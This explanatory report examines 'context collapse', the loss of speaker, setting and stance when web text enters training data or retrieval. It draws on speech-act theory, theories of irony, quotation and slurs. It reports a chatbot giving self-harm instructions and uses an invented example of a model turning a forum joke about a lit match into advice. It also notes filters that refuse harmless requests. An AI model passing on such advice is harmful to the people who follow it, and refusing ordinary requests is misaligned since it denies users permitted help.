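# Context collapse in retrieved and memorized text as a source of harmful model outputs

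## What context collapse means and where it enters a language model

ChatGPT gave journalists instructions for ritual self-harm, as The Atlantic reported in *ChatGPT Gave Instructions for Murder, Self-Mutilation, and Devil Worship* (2025), and some of its phrases resembled the lore of a tabletop war game. Context collapse is one possible explanation for such outputs. Language models learn from text that people wrote for particular readers, in a particular community and tone, and many chatbots also search such text while composing an answer. The model often receives the words without that context, so it can present a player's fantasy or a stranger's joke as straightforward advice.

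A string is a sequence of words considered apart from who produced it, where and why. An utterance is a string that a particular speaker produces on a particular occasion. By producing it, the speaker performs a speech act, such as asserting, threatening or joking. A text's frame is the set of accompanying signals that show its speaker, community, genre and stance, such as a site name, a reply link or a label reading "joke". In this report, context collapse means the loss of a text's frame when the text is put to a new use.

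### From merged audiences to missing sources

The phrase originally described a nearly opposite problem. In the 1950s the sociologist Erving Goffman observed that people present different versions of themselves to different audiences. Joshua Meyrowitz argued in *No Sense of Place* (1985) that radio and television merge those audiences. The civil rights activist Stokely Carmichael, for example, spoke differently to Black and white audiences until broadcasters carried the same speech to both, and he had to choose between the two styles. The researcher danah boyd applied the idea to social network sites, writing at first of "collapsed contexts".

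In *YouTube and You*, the anthropologist Wesch (2009) applied the newer phrase, "context collapse," to people who record personal videos for nobody in particular. First-timers told Wesch and a team of students that they had sat in front of the webcam for hours, unable to decide what to say. "The problem is not lack of context," Wesch wrote. "It is context collapse." The speaker faces every possible viewer at once, including their own future self. Marwick and boyd (2011), in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, found milder versions of this difficulty when they asked Twitter users whom they imagined reading their posts. The 181 people who replied named friends, fans, an ideal reader much like themselves, or no one at all.

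In both studies the speaker has too many audiences. The reader's side appears only in passing, when Marwick and boyd note that people often alter the messages they repost, which "may lose any reference to the original". The philosopher Karen Frost-Arnold later developed the reader's side, arguing that unintended readers of a post may not know the poster, or the norms and goals of the conversation, and so are unlikely to recover what the poster meant. Much training text also lacks the poster's name and the page it appeared on. Bot Populi's *LLM extractivism and the politics of the knowledge commons* calls this situation "disembedding", in which training treats cultural works primarily as data, cut off from the social relations that gave them meaning. The newer sense thus extends the older one, but it departs from Wesch's sentence, because the problem with a stray comment in a training set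 is exactly a lack of context.

Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, apply the term to conversations with AI. They argue that a chatbot treats a dialogue as one long run of text, so it may mix up matters that a person would keep apart, and answer a question about a bill with troubleshooting steps from an earlier question about a software bug. If it retains too little of the dialogue, it loses track of the conversation. They find a related fault with short requests. Someone who asks for advice on a "work conflict" without naming an industry may get a blend of corporate, academic and gig-work norms, because the model falls back on its training text. This case comes closest to the loss of a frame. Sterken and Kirkpatrick reason from the theory of conversation and made-up examples, so their account explains how such failures could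 arise but doesn't estimate how often they do.

Some of the confusion arises because engineers and linguists use the word "context" differently. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) points out that engineers use it to mean either the amount of text a model can process at once or the text the model learned from. Linguists use it to mean the situation in which something is said: the time, the place, and what the people present take for granted. Engineers can therefore greatly increase the first kind of context without adding any of the second. *Pragmatics beyond humans* proposes the term "context frustration" for what users experience when the amount of text grows while shared understanding shrinks.

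Some technical papers use "context collapse" for other faults, which can occur without anyone else's words losing their source. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the loss of information that can occur when a model keeps notes on its task and rewrites all of them at every step. In one run, a single rewrite shrank the notes from 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 122. Accuracy dropped from 66.7 to 57.1, below the 63.7 that the model had reached with no notes. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2026) uses the term for the deterioration of context while a model generates a long text, especially a long chain of reasoning.

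Model collapse, despite its name, is also different from context collapse. It occurs when models degrade because they learn from the output of other models. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) likens such a model to a person in an echo chamber, who repeats errors and forgets whatever is less prominent. According to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), Shumailov and colleagues first formalized the effect and demonstrated it in OPT-125m, a small model. A model trained only on human writing would avoid model collapse but could still be affected by context collapse, for example by repeating a joke as advice.

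### How a model learns, remembers and searches

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It learns these probabilities from its training text, a collection of books, articles and web pages. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next in that text more probable. In symbols, it lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t and x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it.

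The formula shows where a frame can matter. A username or a joke label influences the prediction only if it stands among the preceding tokens, or if those tokens allow a guess at it. Write s for a string, c for the text that survives in front of it and f for the missing frame. The best that a model can then do is to average over the frames that might have been there:

p(s | c) = Σ p(f | c) · p(s | c, f), summed over every possible f.

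Suppose that a tenth of all answers to some household question come from humour boards, where a tenth of answers make the same joke, and that the rest come from repair manuals, which never make it. If the source is given in the model's input or can be inferred from it, the model gives the joke a probability of one in ten on a humour board and zero in a manual. Otherwise, it gives the joke a probability of one in a hundred everywhere. Developers then train the model further on human ratings, which makes harmful answers less likely, so this average does not predict what a finished chatbot will write.

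Memorized text is training text that a model can reproduce exactly or almost exactly. Bowne-Anderson (2024), in *ChatGPT, Author of The Quixote*, noted that models can reproduce significant chunks of it and that particular prompts seem to trigger this. Retrieved text is text that a search step finds, on the web or in a private collection, and adds to the model's input before the model answers. The context window limits the combined length of the input and output.

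Developers can use toxicity classifiers and harm filters to screen training data, users' posts, or a model's inputs and outputs. A toxicity classifier scores text for rudeness, hate or abuse, typically with a number between 0 and 1. A harm filter is any automatic check that blocks, removes or flags text as harmful, and it may use a toxicity score, a list of banned words or a second language model.

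### One joke on its way into training

In an invented example, somebody on the humour board of a home-repair site asks how to get rid of the smell in a cellar. A user called DampDave replies, "Drop a lit match down there. No cellar, no smell." A visitor sees at a glance the board's name at the top of the page and, with the reply, a link to the question, 412 upvotes and a small orange badge that reads "joke".

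Context is first lost during extraction, when a program turns the web page into plain text and discards what looks like menus, buttons and decoration. The badge and the vote count look like buttons, and the board's name sits in a header, which the program may treat as navigation. DampDave's username is more likely to survive, as a stray line above the post. The link between the answer and the question it replies to exists only in the page's code. Plain text can preserve it at best by keeping the question above the answer, which helps only if no other replies come between them.

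Developers then remove duplicates, partly because repetition encourages memorization. Another site might have copied the joke, without its label, into a list of cellar tips. If the procedure keeps that copy and drops the original, the username, board, votes and label are all lost. If it keeps the original, any of these details that survived extraction remain. A procedure that compares single lines puts labels at particular risk, because the word "joke" appears on its own line on thousands of pages and so looks like clutter.

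Filtering comes next. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* mentions using only reliable sources and removing problematic content as two common ways to improve training collections. A toxicity classifier would probably let DampDave's reply through because it insults nobody, but a filter for dangerous instructions might well delete it. At this stage the page's address may still be stored alongside the text in a separate record, so a filter could treat a humour board differently from a repair manual. The address will not reach the model unless the developers write it into the text itself.

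The training program cuts the remaining text into sequences of limited length, and a cut may fall between the question and the reply. If the word "joke" is still in the text, the model can learn what sort of sentence tends to follow it. Even without the label, "No cellar, no smell" has the rhythm of a punchline, which a capable model may recognize from other jokes that kept their labels. Losing the frame therefore makes a misreading more likely, but not certain. After training, the model's weights contain no reliable link from the sentence to its source page, so a user who receives DampDave's words from the model's memory cannot trace them back to that page.

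### The same joke on its way through search

Suppose the chatbot searches instead. Its search system has already split web pages into passages of perhaps a few paragraphs. The heading with the board's name may end up in one passage and the joke in another, and the split may also separate the question from its reply. Designers can prevent some of this by storing the page's title, web address and any labels with every passage.

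When a user asks about a smelly cellar, a ranking program scores passages by how well they match the question. DampDave's reply scores well because it is about cellars and smells. The program may also keep the vote count and use it to raise the reply's rank. This can do harm, because 412 people voted for the reply because it was funny, and the ranking counts their votes as support for a remedy. The username and board affect the rank only if the program weighs the reputation of sources, and the badge affects it only if somebody has built the ranking to use it.

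The system then inserts the best passages into the model's input, and designers have the most freedom at this step. With a few extra tokens, they can print the site, board, username and joke label above each passage. If they omit all of these, DampDave's reply follows a plumber's guide and a health agency's leaflet with nothing to show that the source has changed. This resembles the older sense of context collapse, since talk from several communities shares one undivided space, but now the reader has to sort it out and the speakers are no longer present.

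In the last step, the model paraphrases the text. It might write, "Some homeowners suggest using a lit match to eliminate the odour." This paraphrase drops the punchline, which was the last clue in the wording that the post was a joke, and turns one man on a humour board into "some homeowners". The answer can still include a link to the page, where a reader can see the original context, including the votes and badge. The Atlantic drew a similar contrast with the older web, where someone curious about a demon would have landed on Wikipedia or YouTube, could have judged the material by the site it appeared on, and could have relied on other visitors to flag the worst of it.

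### Three losses and two errors

A text can lose only part of its frame. Without the speaker, the reader cannot tell whether the writer has expertise or belongs to the group that the words are about. Without the community, the reader does not know who the audience was or what it was used to; readers of a humour board, for example, do not expect a remedy. Without the stance, the reader cannot tell whether the writer meant the words, mocked them, quoted them or spoke in character.

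Some parts of the context matter more than others. "DampDave, a member of a home-repair site, recommends a lit match" identifies the speaker and partly identifies the community, but it is worse than the anonymous version because the attribution makes the advice somewhat more credible. "There is an old joke about dropping a match into the cellar" doesn't identify the speaker, but it misleads nobody because it says the advice is a joke. A citation therefore doesn't repair context collapse by itself, since it helps readers who click on it but may reassure those who don't.

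Two errors can result. A chatbot can turn harmless text into harmful advice by offering the match as a remedy, perhaps to somebody whose cellar smells of gas. A harm filter can also block harmless speech, for example by deleting DampDave's post from the humour board or refusing a user who quotes the line and asks why people find it funny. The same missing information can cause both errors. A filter that uses only the text has little basis for distinguishing the joke from an earnest recommendation, so a stricter threshold stops more bad advice but also deletes more jokes. A filter needs some evidence of stance to reliably stop the recommendation and leave the joke alone.

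## What speaker, setting and irony add to words

DampDave's line about the match was a joke because of what he was doing when he posted it. The philosopher J. L. Austin built a theory about what people do by saying things. In *How to Do Things with Words*, Austin (1962) attacked the assumption that to say something is always to state something. In the right circumstances, a person who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet rather than describing one.

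### One sentence, several acts

Austin distinguished three acts that a speaker performs. The locutionary act is saying certain words with a certain sense and reference. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them, such as warning, ordering or promising. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying them, such as alarming or persuading somebody. If a man says "Shoot her!", the locution is those two words, with "her" referring to a particular woman. The illocution may be an order or merely advice, and the perlocution is getting the hearer to shoot. A rough test for telling illocution from perlocution is whether a speaker can perform the act by naming it. A speaker can warn somebody by saying "I warn you that" but can't alarm somebody by saying "I alarm you that". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012), these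 distinctions have "something like canonical status" in more recent work.

Austin divided the locutionary act into layers, and one of them, the phatic act, is close to what a training set stores. It is the bare production of words in grammatical order. Anyone can mimic it, put it in quotation marks, or perform it by reading aloud a Latin sentence they don't understand. Sense and reference belong to another layer, the rhetic act. Because the same words may have a different sense or reference on another occasion, copying a string reliably preserves only the phatic layer.

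The sentence "I'm going to war" shows how much can vary above that layer.

| Speaker and setting | Act performed in saying it | A likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A reservist to a parent, with call-up papers on the table | Breaking the news | Fear |
| A player of a strategy board game, to the other players | Announcing a move | A neighbour reinforces the border |
| A dismissed employee, in a message to a former manager | Threatening | The manager calls the police |
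| A lawyer leaving for a hearing, to a colleague | Joking | A laugh |
| An actor playing a soldier | Pretending to break the news | Tears in the audience |

The lawyer uses "war" to mean a lawsuit, so even the sense of the word has changed. The reservist and the actor mean the same thing by "war", but only the reservist is leaving home. The effect of a message doesn't determine whether it is a threat either, since the manager might laugh at it and it would still be one. Austin's own example was "I shall be there", which can be a promise, a statement of intention or a forecast by someone who knows their own weaknesses. A reader can understand every word of it and still not know whether the speaker has promised to come.

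### Conditions for success

Acts of this kind can fail, and Austin listed six conditions for success. There must be an accepted procedure, and the people and circumstances must be right for it. Everyone involved must carry it out both correctly and completely. If the procedure calls for certain thoughts or intentions, the participants must have them and must behave accordingly afterwards.

When the procedure, the people or the execution is wrong, the act misfires. A man who already has a wife does not marry again by saying the words, and a couple is not married if the ship's purser conducts the wedding instead of the captain. When only the intentions or the later conduct are wrong, Austin calls this an abuse, and the act still takes place. Someone who says "I promise" without meaning to keep the promise has still promised.

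On Austin's account, much of what determines which act a speaker performs is public: who spoke, with what standing, to whom, and in the course of what. He rejected the idea that promising is an inward act that the words merely report, because it would give the bigamist and the defaulting gambler an excuse. A text without its frame is therefore missing more than its writer's private state of mind, which no website ever recorded. It is also missing public information, a good deal of which forum software stores.

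Austin also catalogued the ways speakers show which act they are performing. Some are verbal, such as an explicit "I promise", an imperative, an adverbial phrase like "without fail", or a "therefore" that marks a conclusion. These usually survive when a program extracts the text from a page. Writing can convey tone of voice only through punctuation, italics and word order, which Austin thought crude. Titles and subtitles, such as "Manifesto" or "A Novel", also show which act is being performed, but they sit outside the sentence, and extraction may drop them as it drops a joke badge. Gestures and circumstances are lost unless somebody describes them.

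Writing is also weaker than speech because written utterances "are not tethered to their origin" the way spoken words are to a speaker who is present. Austin noted that the usual remedy is a signature. "This bull is dangerous" signed "John Jones" is a warning from John Jones, but without the name it could be the caption to a photograph.

### Stage promises and detached signs

Austin set aside utterances on stage and in poems, fiction, quotation and jokes. He called such uses "parasitic" on the normal use of language, and said that a promise that an actor makes on stage, or that occurs in a poem, is "in a peculiar way hollow or void". In one of his examples, Walt Whitman does not seriously incite the eagle of liberty to soar. Austin did not count joking as an illocutionary act, so a sense of "speech act" that includes joking is broader than his. The exclusion was harmless in a lecture about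 weddings and bets, but it matters for a collection of web text, which contains many lyrics, stories and jokes.

The French philosopher Jacques Derrida objected in *Signature, Event, Context* (1971) that a theory of language cannot postpone these cases. He argued that a letter counts as writing only if it remains readable after its writer and addressee are both dead. Its signs must therefore be recognizable as the same signs on another occasion, a property Derrida called iterability. But if a reader can recognize a sign again, someone can also take it out of its sentence and put it into another. The argument extends to all language, because listeners must also recognize spoken words across different voices and accents.

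It also extends to Austin's central cases. The words that open a meeting or launch a ship work only because the people present recognize a formula that others have used before. In that sense, even a successful performance is a kind of citation. The actor's promise and the sincere one depend on the same feature, so the actor's no longer looks like an outside accident. Derrida asked what a sign would be if nobody could cite it and its "origin could not be lost on the way."

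Derrida argued that when a sign leaves one context, it always enters another, and that no context rules out all the others. "Green is or" is nonsense as a statement, but a grammar book can use it as an example of nonsense. Derrida did not conclude that detached words can mean anything. Intention still has a role in his account, though it no longer governs everything an utterance can go on to do.

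Part of the attack on Austin assumes that he needs a context that a theorist could specify in full. *"Signature Event Context" and The Possibility of History* notes that Derrida, using a French translation, refers to Austin's "total context", whereas Austin wrote in English of the total speech situation. Austin also complained that the available cues, including circumstances, are "over-rich" and invite equivocation, which suggests he did not think a context could be specified in full.

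The American philosopher John Searle replied in a 1977 essay, which Derrida's book on the dispute, *Limited Inc*, summarizes. Searle argued that the exclusion was only a research strategy, because anyone who wants to know what a promise is had better not start with promises made by actors. He said "parasitic" meant logically dependent and implied no moral judgment. He also accused Derrida of confusing permanence with repeatability. A text can outlive its writer because writing lasts, but words can recur because language has rules, which apply to speech as much as to writing. Searle held that neither fact removes intention, since even a reader who ignores where a sentence came from understands it as "a standing possibility of the corresponding (intentional) speech act", something that a person could use to assert, ask or promise.

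Derrida has the better case on the charge of confusion. A review of the book *Derrida/Searle* observes that Searle did not realize Derrida meant everything he said about writing to apply to speech as well. Searle's position is stronger on intention, however. *Produced and Abandoned* considers a remark that is meant to prompt knowing scepticism but is earnestly believed instead. The speaker cannot control that effect, but it does not follow that the remark meant something else. In Austin's terms, the speaker has lost control of the perlocution, but the illocution is unchanged.

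Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, explained why such mistakes are easy to make. He compared a New York Times report about President Nixon and property taxes with the opening of a novel by Iris Murdoch. Both writers use words almost entirely in their literal sense. The reporter is committed to the truth of the report and must believe it, be able to give evidence for it, and tell readers something that is not already obvious. Murdoch has none of these commitments, because a novelist openly pretends to make assertions, under conventions that suspend the usual rules. Someone who did not understand these conventions would think fiction was lying. Searle concluded that "there is no textual property, syntactical or semantic," that identifies a text as fiction, since only the author's intentions make it so. A reader who knows the conventions but has lost the title page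 may therefore take the novel for a report, and could mistake a war game's lore for instructions in the same way.

These positions have different implications for text cut from its source. If Austin is right, the words alone don't determine which speech act was performed, so a reader also needs to know the speaker and the circumstances. Searle's view adds that there is a fact to recover. DampDave was joking, even if later readers take him seriously, and the board's name is evidence of that. Derrida gives a reason to doubt that recovering the original context is enough, because a chatbot's answer is a new context, and facts about DampDave don't determine what the line does there. The views support compatible practices, which are keeping records of the original speaker and setting and examining the context where the words now appear.

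### Animator, author and principal

A record of who posted something can still point to the wrong person. Goffman, whose work on audiences informed the older sense of context collapse, later divided the speaker into three roles. The animator speaks or types the words, the author chooses them, and the principal is the person or body whose position they express and whom they commit. When a press secretary reads out "We will not negotiate", the secretary is the animator, a speechwriter may be the author, and the government is the principal. A journalist who wants to know whether there will be talks needs the government's position rather than the secretary's private opinion.

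One person usually fills all three roles, so "speaker" is good enough for most purposes. Fiction separates the roles. Searle describes Conan Doyle as pretending to be Dr Watson making assertions in the Sherlock Holmes stories, so Doyle is the author of sentences whose apparent principal, Watson, never existed. Quotation and language model output also separate the roles, and with a model's output it is unclear who the principal is.

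A forum username identifies an account, so at best it identifies the animator. If DampDave had copied his line from a comedian, the username would suggest the wrong author. If he had posted it as an example of terrible advice, he would not be its principal. The principal matters most to someone about to follow the advice, because that person needs to know whether anyone endorses it, and nobody does when the recommendation is a joke.

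### Three accounts of irony

An ironist chooses and writes the words but does not endorse their literal meaning. Suppose another user answers DampDave, "Brilliant. My insurer will be thrilled."

The philosopher Paul Grice explained irony through the assumption that people in a conversation cooperate, which includes not saying what they believe to be false. An ironist breaks that rule so openly that the hearer looks for another point. Grice's example is "X is a fine friend", said of someone who has just betrayed the speaker's secret to a business rival. The hearer, who knows about the betrayal, concludes that the speaker means roughly the opposite. To recognize the irony, a reader must know that the writer disbelieves the words, expects readers to notice, and still has a point to make. The text alone can provide this knowledge only if it is widely known to be false or also states the conflicting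 fact. The reply about the insurer meets neither condition, and the same six words would be sincere under a post about a new smoke alarm.

Grice later recognized that a remark must be more than obviously false to be ironic. If two people pass a car with a smashed window and one says that all its windows are intact, the other will be baffled, because the remark expresses no attitude towards anyone or anything.

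Sperber and Wilson (1981), in *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction*, identified the missing element as an echo. The ironist repeats a thought that somebody has had, or might have had, and shows scorn for it. The remark about the car doesn't work as irony because there was nothing to echo. It would work if the owner had just boasted that nobody ever damages cars on this street. In the reply to DampDave, the echoed thought is that the match is a good idea. The reader must identify that thought, see that the writer is repeating it without holding it, and detect the scorn. The echoed thought is seldom in the string itself and is often in someone else's comment. If it is a common enough hope or cliché, readers can supply it themselves, as with "Lovely weather" in a downpour.

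Unlike the traditional account, on which the ironist simply means the opposite of the words, this account predicts that irony will be harder to recognise without earlier material for the ironist to echo. Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984), in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*, gave readers anecdotes that satisfied the traditional definition, some with such material and some without. The results favoured the echo account. Readers may therefore miss the irony in a comment that has lost the post above it, even when they can see that the words are false.

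Clark and Gerrig (1984), in *On the pretense theory of irony*, proposed instead that an ironist pretends to be an injudicious person addressing an uninitiated audience, and intends the real audience to see through the pretense. On this account, the reply to DampDave is spoken by an imaginary homeowner who is delighted with the match, to imaginary readers who would be delighted too. A reader must know enough about the real writer or the forum to recognize the pretense, and must see whom it ridicules. If the pretense is absurd enough, the string alone can reveal it. In milder cases, nothing in the string shows that the writer is pretending, since some people post such comments sincerely. A model that takes the reply at face value reads it as the uninitiated audience would.

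Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, whose narrator recommends eating the children of the Irish poor, seems to support the pretence account of irony, because the man Swift pretends to be is easier to describe than any person whose thought the whole essay might echo. Defenders of the echo account answered that pretence describes parody well but leaves many ordinary ironies unexplained. Popa-Wyatt (2014) later combined the two accounts, proposing that the ironist pretends to hold one view, perhaps a caricature, to attack another that somebody holds or might hold.

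The dispute is unresolved, but each account gives a reason to keep a different part of the frame. If irony is an echo, the link to the earlier comment is the most valuable part to keep. If it is pretence, the name of the community may matter more, because it indicates who the initiated are. On Grice's account, a reader mainly needs the facts of the situation, which forum members often leave unstated because they already know them.

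### How much the wording can carry

Wording carries a good deal of tone, and people get the joke in anonymous comments every day, so these theories may seem to exaggerate what text lacks without its context. Some stock English phrases, such as "big surprise", are sarcastic more often than not. Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *Irony and relevance*, praised another linguist's discussion of the various markers of echoic use, so even the echo account is compatible with verbal clues.

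Searle's remark about textual properties is compatible with this. It concerns what makes a text fiction, and a text may have several properties that indicate it is fiction even if none makes it fiction. For example, Murdoch's opening sentences report the private thoughts of a second lieutenant in a Dublin garden in 1916, which a reporter could hardly have known.

Some researchers, however, deny that an identifiable ironic tone of voice exists, according to Giora and Attardo's *Irony*. They think irony is recognizable only by its contrast with what surrounds it, for example when a remark does not fit the context. If they are right, a transcript of ironic speech loses no special tone, but a remark without its surroundings loses nearly every sign of irony. How much is lost then depends largely on the length of the text. Swift's essay has pages of mismatch, and even the sentence "I love waiting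 four hours for a bus" contains its own, but the single word "Brilliant" has none without its context.

Even a strong verbal clue has to be combined with an expectation about the source. The rule for combining them is:

odds(joke | phrase) = odds(joke) × p(phrase | joke) / p(phrase | earnest)

Suppose a phrase is twenty times as common in joke answers as in earnest ones. On a humour board where nine answers in ten are jokes, the odds that an answer containing it is a joke are 180 to 1. In a general collection where one answer in a hundred is a joke, the odds are 20 to 99, a chance of about 17 per cent. The phrase is equally strong evidence in both places, but the starting odds differ. A reader who doesn't know the answer came from the humour board has to start from the odds for the whole collection.

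Verbal clues are also easy to fake. A signature works only if it has a repeatable form, as Derrida observed, and that form lets other people imitate it. People can likewise add "just kidding" to a real threat or write a prank in the sober, numbered steps of a repair manual, and deadpan humour depends on leaving out any clue that it is a joke.

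## Quoted words and whether quotation removes the harm

Quotation marks seem more dependable than the clues to irony. Suppose a moderator on DampDave's home-repair site pins a notice: "'Drop a lit match down there' is a joke. Please don't try it." The moderator repeats DampDave's words without recommending them. A filter that searches only for the string would match both the notice and DampDave's post.

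Philosophers would say that DampDave uses the words and the moderator mentions them. In "Jim went to Paris", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), the writer uses a name to talk about a man. In "'Jim' has three letters", the writer mentions the name to talk about the name itself. A good test is to swap in an expression with the same meaning. Replacing "bachelor" with "unmarried man" makes "'Bachelor' has eight letters" false, but it doesn't change the truth of a sentence about actual bachelors. Logicians took the distinction seriously. The philosopher Davidson (1979), in *Quotation*, recalled "a stern sermon on the sin" of confusing use with mention, and W. V. Quine had recommended scrupulous quotation marks as the main practical defence.

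Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, define mention to include words that a writer attributes to somebody else, not only remarks about spelling. They point out that journalists, teachers, lawyers, people giving personal testimony and people answering harmful language all have reason to repeat it. In one of their examples, somebody complains that schools are force-feeding children Islam, and the reply begins, "What do you mean by being forced fed?" The reply has no quotation marks around the borrowed words, which is common in informal writing online. Across 1,826 pairs of a harmful post and a reply, the longest run of words that the two shared averaged 3.44 words. Someone who sees only the reply may therefore have just a few words of the original post and no punctuation to mark them as quoted.

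### What a reader needs when the marks are missing

One account treats a quotation as a name. Quine and the logician Alfred Tarski both described it, though scholars dispute whether either believed it. On this account, the quotation marks and everything between them form a single word with no meaningful parts. Quine wrote that in "'Cicero' has six letters", the man's name matters no more to the logic than the verb "let" inside "letters". This explains why nobody can replace "Cicero" there with "Tully", another name for the same man. Davidson objected that people would then have to learn every quotation separately, as they learn the names of strangers. But anyone who understands quotation marks can follow a quotation of a symbol they have never seen. Defenders reply that some names follow a rule, so that a visitor can work out which street "East 6th Street" is without being told.

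If a quotation is a name for the words inside it, deleting the quotation marks deletes the name. "Cicero has six letters" then becomes a false claim about a Roman, and a reader can repair it only by noticing that the letters must belong to his name. A reader could also repair the moderator's notice, because "Drop a lit match down there is a joke" is ungrammatical. But if a post consisted only of DampDave's sentence in quotation marks, a reader could not tell that the marks had been deleted, because the sentence makes sense without them.

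On Davidson's own theory, quotation marks point to the words inside them. They amount to the phrase "the expression a token of which is here", where a token is a particular written or spoken instance. The quoted words are not part of the statement about them, any more than a fish becomes part of the sentence "I caught this fish today". But in what philosophers call mixed quotation, words are both pointed to and used as part of the statement. If a newspaper writes that the mayor called the plan "a stitch-up", it reports what the mayor thought of the plan and also points to those words as the mayor's own.

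A speaker can also point at words outside the sentence. In one of Davidson's examples, a listener responds to a remark with "Truer words were never spoke". A forum reply such as "This is disgusting" works the same way, and without its reply link it may seem to point at a different post. When quotation marks are missing, some defenders of Davidson hold that they remain in the sentence's underlying structure, while others hold that readers work out which words the speaker meant. In either case, a reader has to realize that somebody is pointing at words and then find them.

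Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig argued in 1990 that quoting is a kind of demonstration. To show how a friend limps, someone might drag one foot. Observers understand that the limp isn't real, and they don't conclude that the friend wears the same shoes, because a demonstration depicts only some features. A quotation may likewise reproduce a person's words and accent but not the volume. De Brabanter (2023) defends a theory of this kind and argues that the evidence counts against any theory that makes quotation marks necessary. The paper finds unmarked quotation even in literary allusion, which readers can recognize only if they know the source or at least notice that the style has changed.

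The philosopher François Recanati's *Open Quotation* (2001) distinguishes two ways quoted words can fit into a sentence. A closed quotation fills the place of a noun, as in "'Cellar' has six letters", while an open quotation does not. One of Recanati's examples of open quotation begins "Stop that John! 'Nobody likes me', 'I am miserable'" and goes on to ask John whether he isn't exaggerating. Without the quotation marks, the speaker seems to be the one who is miserable. Removing the marks from a closed quotation often makes the sentence grammatically odd, but an open quotation can lose them and still be grammatical, so the reader has to keep track of whose voice each sentence is in.

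Mixed quotations carry a similar risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a newspaper report in which the American central banker Alan Greenspan said that an accord with the labor secretary had proved "quite a surprise to both of us". "Us" means Greenspan and the secretary, but without the marks it would mean the journalists. McCullagh (2007) explains in *Understanding Mixed Quotation* that this is because the words inside the marks specify what the quoted person says, not what the reporter says. If a newspaper writes that the mayor will clear the "vermin" out of the park, the insult to the people who sleep there is the mayor's, but if the marks disappear, it seems to be the newspaper's.

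Quotation marks don't prove much either. They may enclose a translation, as when an English writer reports that Kant called certain concepts "empty". They may also mark a word the writer finds odd, or add emphasis, as on a packet labeled Do not "eat"! And they don't show that the writer disapproves, since people also quote slogans they admire. A filter that excused everything inside quotation marks would excuse those slogans, while still catching replies like the one about force-feeding.

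### Why slurs are the hard case

A reporter who quotes a threat doesn't threaten anyone. Slurs are more difficult, partly because "slur" can mean either a kind of word or an action, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* observes. People can slur someone without using language, and printing the word apparently doesn't have to slur anyone. The public often ignores this difference, and Gray (2024), in *How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances*, notes that many headlines accuse people who only mentioned a slur of using it. A headline can therefore give some context for a remark and still misdescribe what the speaker did.

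Printed slurs upset people even when nobody is using them to insult anyone. Stojnić and Lepore (2025), in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, point out that scholarly publications on slurs frequently begin with an apology for mentioning them. To avoid real examples, they use "mudblood", an insult in the Harry Potter novels for wizards whose parents are not wizards. In that world, "Hermione is not a mudblood" would still offend, and they argue that "'mudblood' has 8 letters" would too. Other expressions lose their usual force in such sentences, so someone who explains what "ouch" means is not expressing pain by mentioning the word.

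In *Slurs in quarantine*, Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues (2024) compared how offensive Italian slurs and insults seem in a plain statement ("Y is an S") and in three kinds of report. One put the whole statement in quotation marks, one put only the offensive expression in quotation marks, and one had no quotation marks ("X said that Y is an S"). All three made the words seem less offensive, but still offensive. For slurs, but not for insults, the report without quotation marks seemed more offensive than the fully quoted one. Cepollaro and colleagues suggest that speakers put quotation marks around a slur to distance themselves from it. A writer who paraphrases a direct quotation but keeps the slur would lose that distance.

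Philosophers disagree about where the remaining offence comes from. Christopher Hom places it in the word's meaning. As Stojnić and Lepore summarize this view, someone who calls people by a slur says that they deserve negative moral evaluation because they belong to the group. A reporter who only quotes the word doesn't apply that meaning to anyone and so makes no such claim. *Slurs under quotation* adds that the meaning can still affect a reader's mind, much as a quoted description of surgery can turn someone's stomach. On this account, a quoted slur may well offend people but doesn't normally derogate the group.

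Stojnić and Lepore reject all accounts that explain a slur's offensiveness by its meaning. They argue that slurs for the same group differ in severity, although theorists give them nearly identical meanings, and that a speaker can deny any proposed meaning without contradiction. For example, "Hermione is a mudblood, and I love mudbloods" is consistent, whereas saying that John stopped smoking but never smoked is contradictory. The Hermione sentence is still offensive, which suggests to them that the offence isn't part of what the word means.

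Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argued in 2013 that slurs offend because they are prohibited words, and that anyone who says or writes one breaks the prohibition. This explains why slurs offend even when quoted. Critics answer that people usually ban a slur because something is already wrong with it. A ban alone also doesn't explain how slurs differ from swear words.

Elisabeth Camp, also writing in 2013, argued that a speaker who uses a slur signals allegiance to a perspective, or way of thinking, about the group it targets. A perspective affects what a person notices about the group's members and how they explain it. A reporter who quotes the word signals no such allegiance. However, people don't fully control which perspectives come to mind, so just hearing the word may briefly make a listener think of the group that way.

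These views have different consequences for people whose work requires them to reproduce exact words. Suppose a councillor shouts a slur at a meeting. A newspaper prints it in quotation marks, a clerk copies it into the record of a later trial, and a dictionary lists it.

| View | News report | Court record | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning (Hom) | The councillor derogates the group, but the reporter doesn't | The clerk derogates nobody | The entry explains a derogatory meaning without applying it to anyone |
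| Prohibition (Anderson and Lepore) | Printing the word breaks the ban, which asterisks might avoid | The clerk breaks the ban unless it exempts courts | The entry breaks the ban unless it exempts dictionaries |
| Perspective (Camp) | The reporter signals no allegiance, but readers may briefly see the group as the councillor does | The clerk signals no allegiance, but people who hear the record read aloud may be affected | A bare definition may evoke little of the perspective, and a vivid example sentence more |

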